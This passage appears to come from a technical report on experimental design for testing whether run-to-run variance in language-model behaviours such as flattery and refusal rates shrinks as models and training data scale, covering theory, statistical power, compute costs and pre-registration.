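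Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how far networks of finite width stray from this limit. They describe a network by its predictions and its kernels, which are averages over neurons that measure how similarly the network responds to two inputs. Take one such quantity, q. Its probability across initializations is proportional to exp(wS(q)), where the function S does not depend on width. Near its peak at q∞, S is roughly a constant minus k(q − q∞)²/2, so

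p(q) ∝ exp(−wk(q − q∞)²/2).

This is a normal distribution with variance 1/(kw), so doubling the width halves the variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the theory on 1,000 two-layer networks with 256 neurons each, trained on a single example, and the measured variances matched it closely.

The calculation covers only initialization, and they describe it as rigorous by the standards of physics rather than formal proof. It also requires the network to be wide compared with the problem. In two-layer linear networks of width w trained on P examples, the variance adds a term of order P/w to the training error, and the approximation breaks down as P approaches w. If every example is new, as in most pretraining, the input dimension replaces P.

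Width also differs from parameter count. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so 1/w scales roughly as one over the square root of the parameter count. Geiger and colleagues used this conversion in their 2019 work on handwritten digits. A disposition with a = 1 in width has a = 0.5 in parameters, so a thousandfold increase in parameters would reduce its R by a factor of only about 32. Anyone who publishes an exponent should therefore say what N counts.

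### Experiments on width

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested the 1/w law on networks that sort pictures of clothes into two groups, with 20 initializations per width. The variance of the output fell as 1/w both in lazy training, where the weights barely move and the network keeps its initial internal features, and in feature training, where it learns new ones. To see this clearly, the team had to cut the training set from 10,000 images to 1,000, because the larger set would have needed wider networks.

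Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used larger networks and harder tasks, including language modeling. As width grew, the networks agreed more closely in their predictions on individual test items as well as in their average loss. The width needed for close agreement was about 128 for a simple image task, 512 for ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs), and 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles).

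Agreement was best early in training. Later, the narrow networks performed worse, and averaging the outputs of many of them did not match the performance of one wide network. Narrowness therefore shifts the mean as well as adding variance. When Vyas and colleagues fitted late training losses to a power law in width plus a constant, the exponents depended on the task and were far from the 1 that the theory predicts. These fits were to average loss, so they provide little direct evidence about the exponent of R, but they suggest that an experimenter should estimate it instead of assuming it is 1.

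### Variance that survives at infinite width

The 1/w law depends on the parameterization, the rule that sets how initial weights and learning rates change with width. An untrained network computes a random function. If its output is a sum of w independent terms divided by w, the variance falls as 1/w. If the sum is divided by √w instead, the variance stays the same at every width, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

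Training does not always erase this initial function. In the lazy limit with squared error, the trained prediction for an input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ(x)(yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)),

where f₀ is the initial function, yᵢ is the target for training example xᵢ, and the coefficients cᵢ(x) depend on how x relates to the training inputs. On the training examples themselves, f₀ cancels out. On an input unlike any of them, the coefficients are close to zero and the random initial value remains. Behavior in unfamiliar situations could then differ between runs at any width, even if behavior on familiar inputs did not.

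In their 2020 experiment, Geiger and colleagues subtracted each network's initial function, so the variance they measured excludes that function's contribution. They report that omitting the subtraction made no difference unless the output scale was large, but their test images resembled the training images.

The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a scaling rule that lets networks of every width learn features and makes the initial function average out. Vyas and colleagues found consistent predictions across widths with μP, but not with the parameterization that produces lazy training in wide networks. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that the standard parameterization and μP can be made to match at any chosen width. The choice between them affects only how networks of different widths relate to one another, which is what a test of self-averaging measures. A disposition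 might therefore self-average under one scaling rule and not under another.

### From predictions to dispositions

These results concern single outputs, while a disposition is a rate that depends on many outputs. If the rate is a smooth function g of some quantity q that varies between runs, then for small deviations

g(q) ≈ g(q∞) + g′(q∞)(q − q∞), so V ≈ g′(q∞)² × Var(q).

If Var(q) falls as 1/w, so does V. For example, let q be the log-odds that a model flatters the user. The slope of the flattery rate p with respect to q is p(1 − p). At a rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 0.4 in the log-odds becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 3.6 percentage points, in the rate. Quadrupling the width halves both standard deviations.

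The slope also matters when comparing dispositions with test error. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the average network's decision boundary lies close to the position that minimizes error. The slope is zero at that minimum, so a small shift of the boundary barely changes the error. A flattery rate need not be at a minimum, so its spread could shrink more slowly with width than the spread in test error.

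The approximation fails near a decision threshold. Suppose that a model always gives its most likely answer, so it flatters whenever the log-odds of flattery are above zero, and that on one prompt the log-odds average 0.1 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 at a width of 1,000. If they are normally distributed, about 60% of runs flatter on this prompt, and the variance of the behavior is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. At a width of 16,000, the standard deviation is 0.1 and 84% of runs flatter, so the variance is still 0.13, more than half its original value. It drops to 0.02 only at a width of 64,000. If the average were exactly zero, the variance would stay at 0.25 at every width.

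The share of prompts close enough to the threshold to flip between runs shrinks as 1/√w. The average variance per prompt then also falls as 1/√w, so response profiles become reproducible more slowly than the theory of single outputs suggests. The average rate can still follow the 1/w law because the prompts cross the threshold at different points, which smooths out the jumps. Sampling answers at random has a similar effect.

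Training can have thresholds as well. Some small networks memorize their examples and only much later learn to generalize, a transition called grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to generalize was typically 8% of the mean, but it reached 18% for a setting near the boundary, where chance could decide whether a network generalized before training ended. If a disposition appears abruptly at some model size, R may peak there too. A series of sizes that starts at such a peak would show a steep decline in R that does not continue at larger sizes.

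### Why the dataset must grow too

A larger model does not make a small data sample more representative. As the width increases, networks trained on one sample converge to the same function, but that function differs from sample to sample. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separated these effects by training 100 networks at each width, with ten seeds on each of ten data samples. In networks with enough parameters to fit the data, the variance due to the seeds fell steadily with width. The variance due to the samples rose slowly and then leveled off. An experimenter who enlarged only the model could mistake such a plateau for a lack of self-averaging.

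Enlarging only the dataset has the opposite problem. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained networks to learn a polynomial, crossing 20 training sets with 20 initializations for 400 networks per setting. As the training set grew, initialization accounted for a growing share of the error. That share passed one half at a dataset size P roughly proportional to √w, where w is the network's width. This is because an infinitely wide network's error on this task falls as 1/P², while the variance due to initialization is of order 1/w, and the two are equal when P is about √w.

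### A grid of sizes

To separate the two effects, the experimenter can train every model size on every dataset size, with several runs in each cell. With D for the number of training tokens, a simple curve to fit is

R = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + C.

The first term is the variation that averages out as the model grows, the second is the variation that does so as the dataset grows, and C is the variation that never averages out. If C is zero and both exponents are positive, the disposition self-averages when model and data grow together.

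Suppose that in the smallest cell the first two terms are both 0.02 and C is 0.002, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. The fit then predicts:

| | Original data | 64 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| **64 times the model** | 0.025 | 0.005 |

With the original data, R cannot fall below 0.022, however large the model is. Someone who varied only model size would mistake this value for the true floor, which is eleven times lower.

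The curve has five unknowns, so a two-by-two grid cannot determine it. A four-by-four grid has 16 cells, enough to fit the curve and check the fit. Some cells will be of little use. If the grid runs from 50 million to 3.2 billion parameters and from 1 billion to 64 billion tokens, the largest model gets as little as 0.3 tokens per parameter, and a model trained on so little text may not have the disposition. The experimenter can drop such cells as long as each remaining model size has at least two dataset sizes, and each dataset size at least two model sizes.

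Adding the terms assumes that the effect of model size is the same for every dataset size. Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear networks give a reason to doubt this, because their variance from initialization grows with P/w. If the fit consistently errs in the same direction for small models trained on large datasets, it may need a term that grows with D and shrinks with N. The experiment also needs several dataset sizes, because the variance may not fall smoothly as the dataset grows. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) describes how a spike in run-to-run variance can make a single run less reliable even as the training set grows.

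A positive C can have several causes. In the image generators of *The FID Lottery*, training adds fresh noise at every step, and this noise "neither fades with compute nor averages across width". C could also be positive because the initial function survives training, because the random draws in some fixed part of the recipe matter, or because the experimenter has not corrected for using a finite set of test prompts. A positive C therefore shows only that something does not average out under this particular way of scaling up.

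### What to hold constant

**Tokens per parameter.** Developers usually give larger models more data. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, N and D grow in proportion, and the two decaying terms become hard to separate. That is acceptable when the aim is to predict the next model in the same series. If every model instead gets the same number of tokens, larger models get less data per parameter and may finish at a different stage of learning, which can reverse a trend. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that wider image classifiers had more variance than narrower ones after equal training time, because they had learned faster, but less variance at equal training accuracy. Vyas and colleagues limit their conclusions to a fixed training time and make no claim about what happens when width and training time grow together.

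**Learning rate.** *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains that changing a network's width also changes the scale of its activations and updates, so a learning rate tuned at one width may not suit another. If the same rate is well tuned for small models and almost unstable for large ones, R may rise with size for that reason alone. Tuning each size separately avoids this, but the chosen rates can then vary by chance. μP instead sets the rates by a rule. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), transformers trained under μP had consistent loss curves across widths, although the best learning rate still drifted slightly. Basic μP covers only width, so an experimenter who also increases depth, batch size or training length needs further rules, such as those in *Completed Hyperparameter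 Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025).

Increasing width and depth together makes it unclear which one changed R. Neal and colleagues found that variance changed differently with depth than with width. Commercial model families usually increase both, so a test that varies only width fits the theory better but is less like how models are scaled in practice.

**Post-training.** If every model gets 10,000 preference examples, drawn afresh for each run, the variance from that draw may not shrink as the model and the pretraining data grow, and it would then appear in C. Using more examples for larger models could remove this floor, but then a fall in R might come from the additional examples. Developers who keep the size of their post-training set fixed should do the same in the experiment.

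Even when every model answers the same prompts, evaluation noise can change with model size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the sampling error in measured loss was smaller for larger models and for models trained on more tokens, so the noise correction should be estimated separately in each cell.

The disposition must also exist at the smallest size. Pilot runs at the smallest and largest sizes can show whether the mean rate is far enough from 0% and 100%, and 10% to 90% is a reasonable target. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does not report relative spreads for its refusal rates because the means are near zero. If the smallest models cannot do the task, researchers can make the prompts easier instead of excluding those models, as long as every size gets the easier prompts and they still cover the intended class of situations.

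### Pretraining from scratch or fine-tuning released models

Fine-tuning one released model of each size several times avoids the expense of repeated pretraining, but it measures only V_P, the variance between post-training runs of one base model, and not V_B, the variance between base models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used this design for reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with three seeds at 7 billion parameters and three at 32 billion. If V_P fell to zero with size while V_B stayed constant, the disposition would seem to self-average even though a new pretraining run could change it.

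As models grow, pretraining variance and fine-tuning variance can move in opposite directions. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. On individual questions, fine-tuning variance rose from 0.036 in the smallest model to 0.043 in the largest, while pretraining variance fell from 0.017 to 0.007. Fine-tuning one released model per size would have shown only the increase, although total variance fell slightly.

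Each released model is also only one of the many models its training recipe could have produced. If the 7-billion-parameter model happens to be unusually sensitive to fine-tuning, its spread across fine-tuning runs will look like an effect of size, and adding more runs will not correct this. Developers may also have changed the data or architecture between sizes.

Fine-tuning released models is still the right experiment for a company that has already chosen its base model and wants to know how much the results of its post-training can vary. It also works at sizes where few groups could afford to repeat pretraining. For a claim about the whole recipe, the experimenter can repeat pretraining at the smaller sizes and only post-training at the larger ones. The smaller models then show how V_B changes with size, but the experimenter still has to extrapolate its value in the largest models.

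## Number of runs, statistical power and cost

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it more than a few times. *ReScraper* (2026), which tests a way of cleaning web text, measures seed variance with five runs per corpus at its smallest model size (400 million parameters) and describes this as common practice. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters once per configuration, except for two 3-billion-parameter configurations that they repeated with three seeds. A few runs are often enough to compare the average scores of two recipes, but a test of self-averaging needs many more because it compares variances.

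### Why variances need more runs than means

In *ReScraper*, five models trained on its corpus averaged 0.154 on a combined benchmark score, and five trained on a rival corpus averaged 0.142. The standard deviations were just under 0.004 and the two sets of scores did not overlap, so there is little doubt that the first corpus did better. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation for the first corpus could be anywhere from 0.0023 to 0.011.

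That range comes from the chi-square distribution. If outcomes are normal and s² is the sample variance of n runs, then (n − 1)s²/V follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This assumes that each run has so many test responses that evaluation noise is negligible. Dividing n − 1 by the distribution's upper and lower 2.5% points gives the 95% interval as a multiple of the estimate:

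| Runs | Interval for the variance | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 40 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report such an interval for their three Greek-reasoning runs. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, with an interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

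The relative standard error of a mean is √(R/n), which is small when the runs are similar. For a variance it is √(2/(n − 1)), which depends only on the number of runs. If R is 0.04, ten runs give the mean to within about 6% and the variance to within about 47%. Estimating the variance to within 6% would take about 500 runs.

### A test with two sizes

Suppose an experimenter trains three small models and three models a hundred times larger to test whether the variance is lower in the large ones. Let F be the small models' sample variance divided by the large models' sample variance. With three runs per size, if the true variances are equal, the probability that F exceeds x is 1/(1 + x). Setting this to 5% gives x = 19, so the small models' sample variance must be at least 19 times as large for the experimenter to report a decline.

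If the true ratio of variances is λ, the chance of passing that threshold (the power of the test) is

power = λ/(λ + 19).

With a hundredfold difference in size, λ = 100ᵃ. The power is 84% when a = 1 (λ = 100), 34% when a = 0.5 (λ = 10) and 14% when a = 0.25 (λ ≈ 3.2). These figures assume normal outcomes, independent runs, negligible evaluation noise and the same mean at both sizes, so that the ratio of V equals the ratio of R.

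Three runs per size can therefore detect strong self-averaging, but a negative result is only weak evidence against it, because the test misses a tenfold fall in variance about two times in three. With ten runs per size, the threshold drops from 19 to 3.2, and the power is about 95% for a = 0.5 and 50% for a = 0.25.

### The precision of the decay exponent

With several sizes, the experimenter can estimate a by fitting a straight line to ln V against ln N. The slope is −a. For normal outcomes, the variance of ln s² is about 2/(n − 2), whatever V is. If every size has n runs, the usual formula for the error of a slope gives

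SE(a) ≈ √( (2/(n − 2)) / S ), where S = Σ (ln Nᵢ − mean of ln N)².

With five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ten runs at each size, S is 7.06 and the variance of ln s² is 0.25. The standard error is therefore √(0.25/7.06), or about 0.19, and the 95% interval extends about 0.37 on either side of the estimate.

Fifty runs arranged like this clearly distinguish a = 1 from a = 0. They usually distinguish a = 0.5 from either value (the power to detect 0.5 is about 85%). This matters because an exponent of 1 in width corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 in parameter count. Fifty runs can't reliably distinguish a = 0.25 from a = 0 (the power is only about 38%).

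The true exponent for language models could well be lower still. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much models of the same size disagree in their next-token predictions. This disagreement, which behaves much like a variance, fell as a power of parameter count, with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.20. Dispositions may behave differently, since a refusal rate averages over many predictions and post-training changes it. But if a were 0.20, 80% power would require about 46 runs at each of the five sizes above, and about 280 if a were 0.08.

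Spreading the sizes further apart also improves precision. With ten runs at each of five evenly spaced sizes, the standard error is about 0.14 if the sizes span a factor of 100 and about 0.09 if they span a factor of 1,000. Moving all fifty runs to the smallest and largest of the original sizes would reduce the error from 0.19 to 0.12, but two sizes can't show whether the variance is leveling off.

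The real error is larger than the formula suggests, partly because R also depends on the estimated mean, which adds about 4R/n to the variance of log R. With ten runs per size, this raises the standard error from 0.188 to only 0.194 when R is 0.04, but to 0.22 when R is 0.25.

Evaluation noise can be a larger problem. Subtracting it lowers the estimate of V but not the estimate's standard error, so the relative error is multiplied by the ratio of observed variance to V. In the earlier example with 400 responses per run, the observed variance was 4 squared points and V was 1.75. If that ratio held at every size, the standard error of a would be 0.43 instead of 0.19. If V shrinks as models grow, the ratio is usually highest in the largest models. Suppose a behavior has a mean rate of 20% at every size, an R of 0.04 at 14 million parameters, and a = 0.5. Keeping the noise below a tenth of V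 at 410 million parameters would then take about 5,400 responses per run, if each response has its own prompt.

Unequal numbers of runs also cause a bias. The logarithm of a sample variance is too low on average, by 0.58 with three runs and 0.12 with ten. If the largest of the five sizes had three runs and the others ten, an ordinary line fit would overestimate a by about 0.11. It is better to fit the observed variances directly by maximum likelihood, treating each as a chi-square draw around V plus the known noise. This removes most of the bias and also works for sizes where subtracting the noise gives a negative V, which has no logarithm.

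### Outcomes that are not normal

The chi-square intervals depend on normality far more than intervals for means do. For any distribution, the squared relative error of the sample variance is

2/(n − 1) + κ/n,

where κ is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few runs lie far from the rest.

Suppose that flattery appears in about 10% of responses in 90% of runs and in about 40% of responses in the rest, with little variation inside each group. The standard deviation across runs is 9 points and κ is 5.1. With ten runs, the relative error of the variance is 86% instead of 47%, and the chance that all ten belong to the common group is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they do, the experimenter sees almost no spread and computes a narrow interval around a variance that is far too small. With three runs, the chance that all belong to the common group is 73%.

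The test with two sizes then gives false positives. Even if the proportions of the groups are the same in small and large models, there is a 20% chance that the three small models include both kinds while the three large ones are all of the common kind. This would nearly always look like a significant decline. An even split between two groups has the opposite effect, because κ is −2. The relative error with ten runs is then only 15%, and the normal interval is too wide.

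Bootstrapping avoids assuming a normal distribution. The analyst repeatedly samples the runs with replacement and recomputes a each time. The analyst must sample whole runs, because resampling responses keeps the same ten runs in every sample. The interval for V then shrinks toward zero width as the test gets longer, even with no additional runs. Resampling prompts has the same limitation. Chang and colleagues point out that the intervals for their pretraining reruns show how the results might change with other prompts but not with other base models. When several post-trained models share a base model, the analyst should sample base models and keep all the models derived from each one together.

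Bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of runs. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times and has zero variance. If the data contain no runs from a rare group, neither will any resample.

### What a run costs

Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *DataDecide* to compare the compute budgets of their experiments. If D grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N², so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train.

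The ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues give a baseline for estimating compute. Each run used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 A100-hours, to train on 210 billion tokens (30 per parameter). All ten took about 153,000 A100-hours. With the same number of tokens per parameter and the same efficiency, a 700-million-parameter run would take about 153 A100-hours and a 70-million-parameter run about 1.5. In practice, small runs need somewhat more because small models use the chips less efficiently.

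Testing takes little compute by comparison. Chang and colleagues generated and judged roughly 125,000 responses from a model in about 1.9 hours on one H200, a newer chip. Evaluation noise is therefore the error that takes the least compute to reduce, and there is seldom a good reason to let it spoil an estimate of V.

### Many small runs or a few large ones

A budget of about 15,000 A100-hours would be enough to train one model of the reference size, but a single model gives no estimate of V. Each design below uses about the same amount of compute, with 30 training tokens per parameter. The last three columns give the power to detect a decline for different values of a.

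| Runs | Size ratio | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 40M and 3 of 4B | 100 | 84% | 34% | 14% |
| 12 of 40M and 12 of 2B | 50 | over 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 48 of 40M and 48 of 1B | 25 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Many smaller runs are clearly better for measuring the exponent, even though they cover a narrower range of sizes. But they provide no data above 1 billion parameters, so they would miss a floor that appears only in larger models. An experimenter who wants to make claims about frontier models has to weigh a precise trend with a long extrapolation against an imprecise trend with a slightly shorter extrapolation. However, three runs at the top of the size range are rarely worth the money, because they can neither establish a floor nor rule one out.

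Adding more small models does little to raise power, because the size with the fewest runs limits the precision. In the design with three 4B models, training a hundred 40M models instead of three would add only about 50 A100-hours, but it would raise the power at a = 0.5 just from 34% to about 40%.

When comparing two model sizes, the best allocation makes the number of runs at each size inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per run. If cost grows as N², a model ten times larger should get a tenth as many runs, and those runs will cost ten times as much in total. The rule is only a guide when it gives the larger size fewer than about eight runs, because it relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for very small samples.

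### Same-seed reruns and post-training runs

A same-seed rerun of pretraining takes as much compute as a fresh run. Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200-hours for each rerun of their 1-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 100 billion tokens. Post-training an existing base model once more took about 32 H200-hours, including testing, so one rerun used as much compute as 23 or 24 extra post-trained models.

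Reruns are best done on small models. If an experimenter repeats each of 60 runs once, reusing that run's seed, the correlation within the 60 pairs estimates the share of V that the seeds determine. Assuming normality, 60 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a share of about a third. At 1 billion parameters, the repeats would take about 45,000 H200-hours. At 100 million parameters and 30 tokens per parameter, pretraining them would take fewer than 200 A100-hours.

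Extra post-training runs are good value for estimating a recipe's mean. With b base models and k post-training runs of each, the variance of the mean is V_B/b + V_P/(bk). The most economical k is

k = √( (cost of a base model / cost of a post-training run) × (V_P/V_B) ).

With these compute requirements and the earlier estimates of 7.3 for V_B and 4.4 for V_P, k is about 4. Starting from three base models with one post-training run each, adding a second run for each model lowers the standard error of the mean from 2.0 to 1.8 points and takes about 95 H200-hours. Adding a fourth base model instead lowers it to 1.7 points but takes almost 780 H200-hours.

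Extra post-training runs help much less with estimating V_B, because they make each base model's average more precise but don't add independent pretraining runs. With three base models, the interval for the variance between their averages extends from 0.27 to 40 times the estimate, however many post-training runs there are.

Software changes can lower costs too. Chang and colleagues changed how the eight chips divided up stored data during fine-tuning, which cut the compute needed to train a post-trained model from 66 to 30 H200-hours. But this also changed the order in which numbers were added, so they kept nearly all their main comparisons within one setup. An experimenter should make such changes before the main runs and then use the same setup throughout.

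### Released model suites

Few groups can afford dozens of pretraining runs, but some have published theirs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of the five sizes used above, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Retraining all fifty models would take about 21,000 A100-hours by the 6ND rule and the reference efficiency. Someone who downloads them needs compute only for post-training and testing, which would take less than 1,000 H200-hours for all fifty by the estimates above. Testing a disposition such as refusal requires post-training because the released models only predict text.

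Every PolyPythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 tokens per parameter for the largest models and over 21,000 for the smallest. A fit to the finished models therefore shows how V changes with N at a fixed D, and variance from the data sample can be mistaken for a floor. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so an experimenter could keep tokens per parameter constant by using earlier ones. But the learning rate is still high at those checkpoints, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues decided that they could not reliably measure the effect of training length in the public multi-seed families.

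In the main PolyPythias runs, one seed sets the initialization, the data order and the way documents are grouped into sequences. EleutherAI's documentation page for *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six more runs at 160 million parameters, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights. The runs that vary the initial weights are the ones Tang and colleagues found to be mislabeled. Even with correct labels, three runs of each kind would be too few to compare the variance due to data order with the variance due to initial weights.

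DataDecide covers 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. All its models train on 100 tokens per parameter, so N and D grow together, and batch size and learning rate follow a rule based on model size. The project took about 820,000 H100 hours. Initialization and data order again share a seed. Magnusson and colleagues state that below 1 billion parameters the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the training budget, but they also analyze fully trained 150-million-parameter models with three seeds. Comparing a model's variance with that of a finished one therefore requires checking how many steps it has completed.

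Three runs of one recipe give only a rough estimate of V, but pooling the 25 recipes gives 50 degrees of freedom, two from each. The average V within recipes is then about as precise as it would be with 51 runs of a single recipe. With full runs at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the standard error of the exponent a would be about 0.15. This exponent describes the average over recipes, so individual recipes could behave differently. If V differs greatly between recipes, a few could dominate the average, and the standard error would be larger.

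### Fixing the analysis in advance

A test of self-averaging involves many choices, including the scale, the prompts, the sizes and which runs to count. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that shows a decline. Pre-registration means publishing the choices before collecting the data.

Excluding runs needs care because it can distort the estimate of a, and because unstable training is one of the ways in which runs of the same recipe can differ. For example, an analyst might want to drop two of the ten largest PolyPythias as failures because their training loss spiked suddenly. Removing the two most extreme runs from ten ordinary, normally distributed ones roughly halves the variance. If this happened only at the largest of the five sizes, it would raise the estimate of a by almost 0.2, about as much as its standard error.

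Registered rules need realistic tolerances. Chang and colleagues registered a rule that if their small rerun exceeded the 1% limit, they would stop and diagnose the problem before training any 1-billion-parameter model. The rerun exceeded the limit, and they went ahead with the training after the diagnosis, disclosing that the diagnosis itself was not part of the registered plan. Two small pilot runs would have shown that 1% was too strict.

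### An example plan

This plan tests whether a model's refusal rate on borderline medical questions self-averages as the model and dataset grow together at 30 tokens per parameter. Each run uses fresh seeds for everything and includes post-training once.

| Parameters | Runs | A100-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 60 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 100M | 60 | 3 | 190 |
| 300M | 40 | 28 | 1,100 |
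| 1B | 20 | 310 | 6,200 |
| 3B | 8 | 2,800 | 22,500 |

Pretraining takes about 30,000 A100-hours. Post-training and testing add about 4,200 H200-hours, based on the compute Chang and colleagues used. This assumes that a 3B model needs three times as much compute as a 1B model, and that the two smallest sizes need as much as the 150M models in that study. Judging from the GPU-hours the two groups used for pretraining, an H200-hour does the work of about 1.4 A100-hours, so post-training and testing take the equivalent of about 5,800 A100-hours. Repeating each 100M run once with the same seed, to measure hardware noise, takes another 1,500. The total is about 37,000 A100-hours, or 2.4 times the compute of the reference run.

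The primary measure is the variance across runs of the log-odds of refusal, corrected for sampling noise and the limited number of prompts. Each run is tested on 1,000 prompts, with five responses per prompt. All other measures, including response profiles, are secondary. A pilot of two runs at the smallest and largest sizes checks that the mean refusal rate is between 10% and 90%. If it isn't, the experimenter changes the prompts at every size before the main runs start.

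The smallest exponent of interest is 0.25, at which a hundredfold larger model has a 44% lower standard deviation. A slower decline would be of little use to a developer. The standard error of a is about 0.08 under ideal conditions and 0.09 if evaluation noise is a tenth of V at every size. With that noise, the plan has about 86% power to detect an exponent of 0.25, but it would probably miss the slowest declines that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in next-token predictions.

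The experimenter reports a decline if the one-sided 95% lower bound on a is above zero, and a decline too slow to matter if the upper bound is below 0.25. Both conditions can hold. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive, and the experimenter does not keep adding runs until one does. The bounds come from the likelihood fit, with a bootstrap over runs as a check.

The experimenter replaces a run only if the hardware failed, the data files were corrupt or the loss became infinite or undefined, and decides this before anyone tests the model for refusals. Runs with loss spikes stay in. The same rules apply at every size, and the published results list every replaced run and the reason for replacing it.

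## Reading the trend when runs cluster or fail

A fall in R suggests that runs become more alike as models grow, but R can also fall when runs form two distinct groups and a larger share of them ends up in one group, even if the groups stay as far apart as ever. Runs that fail during training can also distort the trend, whether the analyst drops or keeps them.

### How clusters affect R

Suppose that a share p of runs acquires a behavior and shows it at a rate h, while the other runs never show it. The mean rate is ph and the variance is p(1 − p)h², so

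R = p(1 − p)h² / (ph)² = (1 − p)/p.

If p rises from 0.2 in small models to 0.8 in models a hundred times larger, R falls sixteenfold, from 4 to 0.25, which would look like a decay exponent of 0.6. Yet the variance is 0.16h² at both sizes, and each run still either has the behavior or lacks it.

If p shrinks instead, R grows. At p = 0.01 it is 99, although 99 runs out of 100 behave identically.

In general, let the clusters have average rates h₁ and h₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀. Then

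V = p(1 − p)(h₁ − h₀)² + ps₁² + (1 − p)s₀².

The same fall in R can therefore have different causes. For example, if small models split evenly between rates of 10% and 40%, with no spread inside the clusters, R is 0.36. R would fall to about 0.06 if nine in ten large models had a rate of 40% and the rest 10%, or if large models split evenly between 19% and 31%. In the first case, a developer still has a one-in-ten chance of getting a model that behaves very differently from the others, while in the second, every run is 6 points from the mean.

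Using log-odds only partly solves this problem, because their variance also depends on p(1 − p). The variance would be the same at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, but it would be almost two-thirds lower at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5.

### Clusters in trained networks

Most experiments have too few runs to show clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 200 seeds at each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. One series compared seven widths, and another compared eight depths.

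None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. Once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. As the networks grew further, both the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually. The most common score jumped, at a larger size than where the clusters first appeared. Someone with a single run per size could have seen a smooth rise or an abrupt jump, depending on the seeds.

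The share of successful runs can fall as size increases. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, widening the network first lowered this share and then raised it, while the successful runs kept improving. By the mixture formula, R would rise and then fall.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To imitate separate runs with less compute, they gave 80 copies new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B copies formed two clusters. One had almost 0% accuracy because its models did not follow the answer format, and the other was at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5B copies scored around 25% or higher. But the models' loss on the questions, a continuous measure, still showed clusters at both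 sizes, including some not visible in the accuracy scores.

The experiment most like a test of dispositions trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main one, but the test sentences distinguished the two. With one particular training mixture and 80 seeds per setting, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% correct because they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks differed more from one another. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

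These results show that runs can form clusters and that the share of runs in each cluster can change with size. The tasks were narrow and the networks trained from scratch were tiny, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often runs cluster on refusal or flattery.

### Different outcomes or different timing

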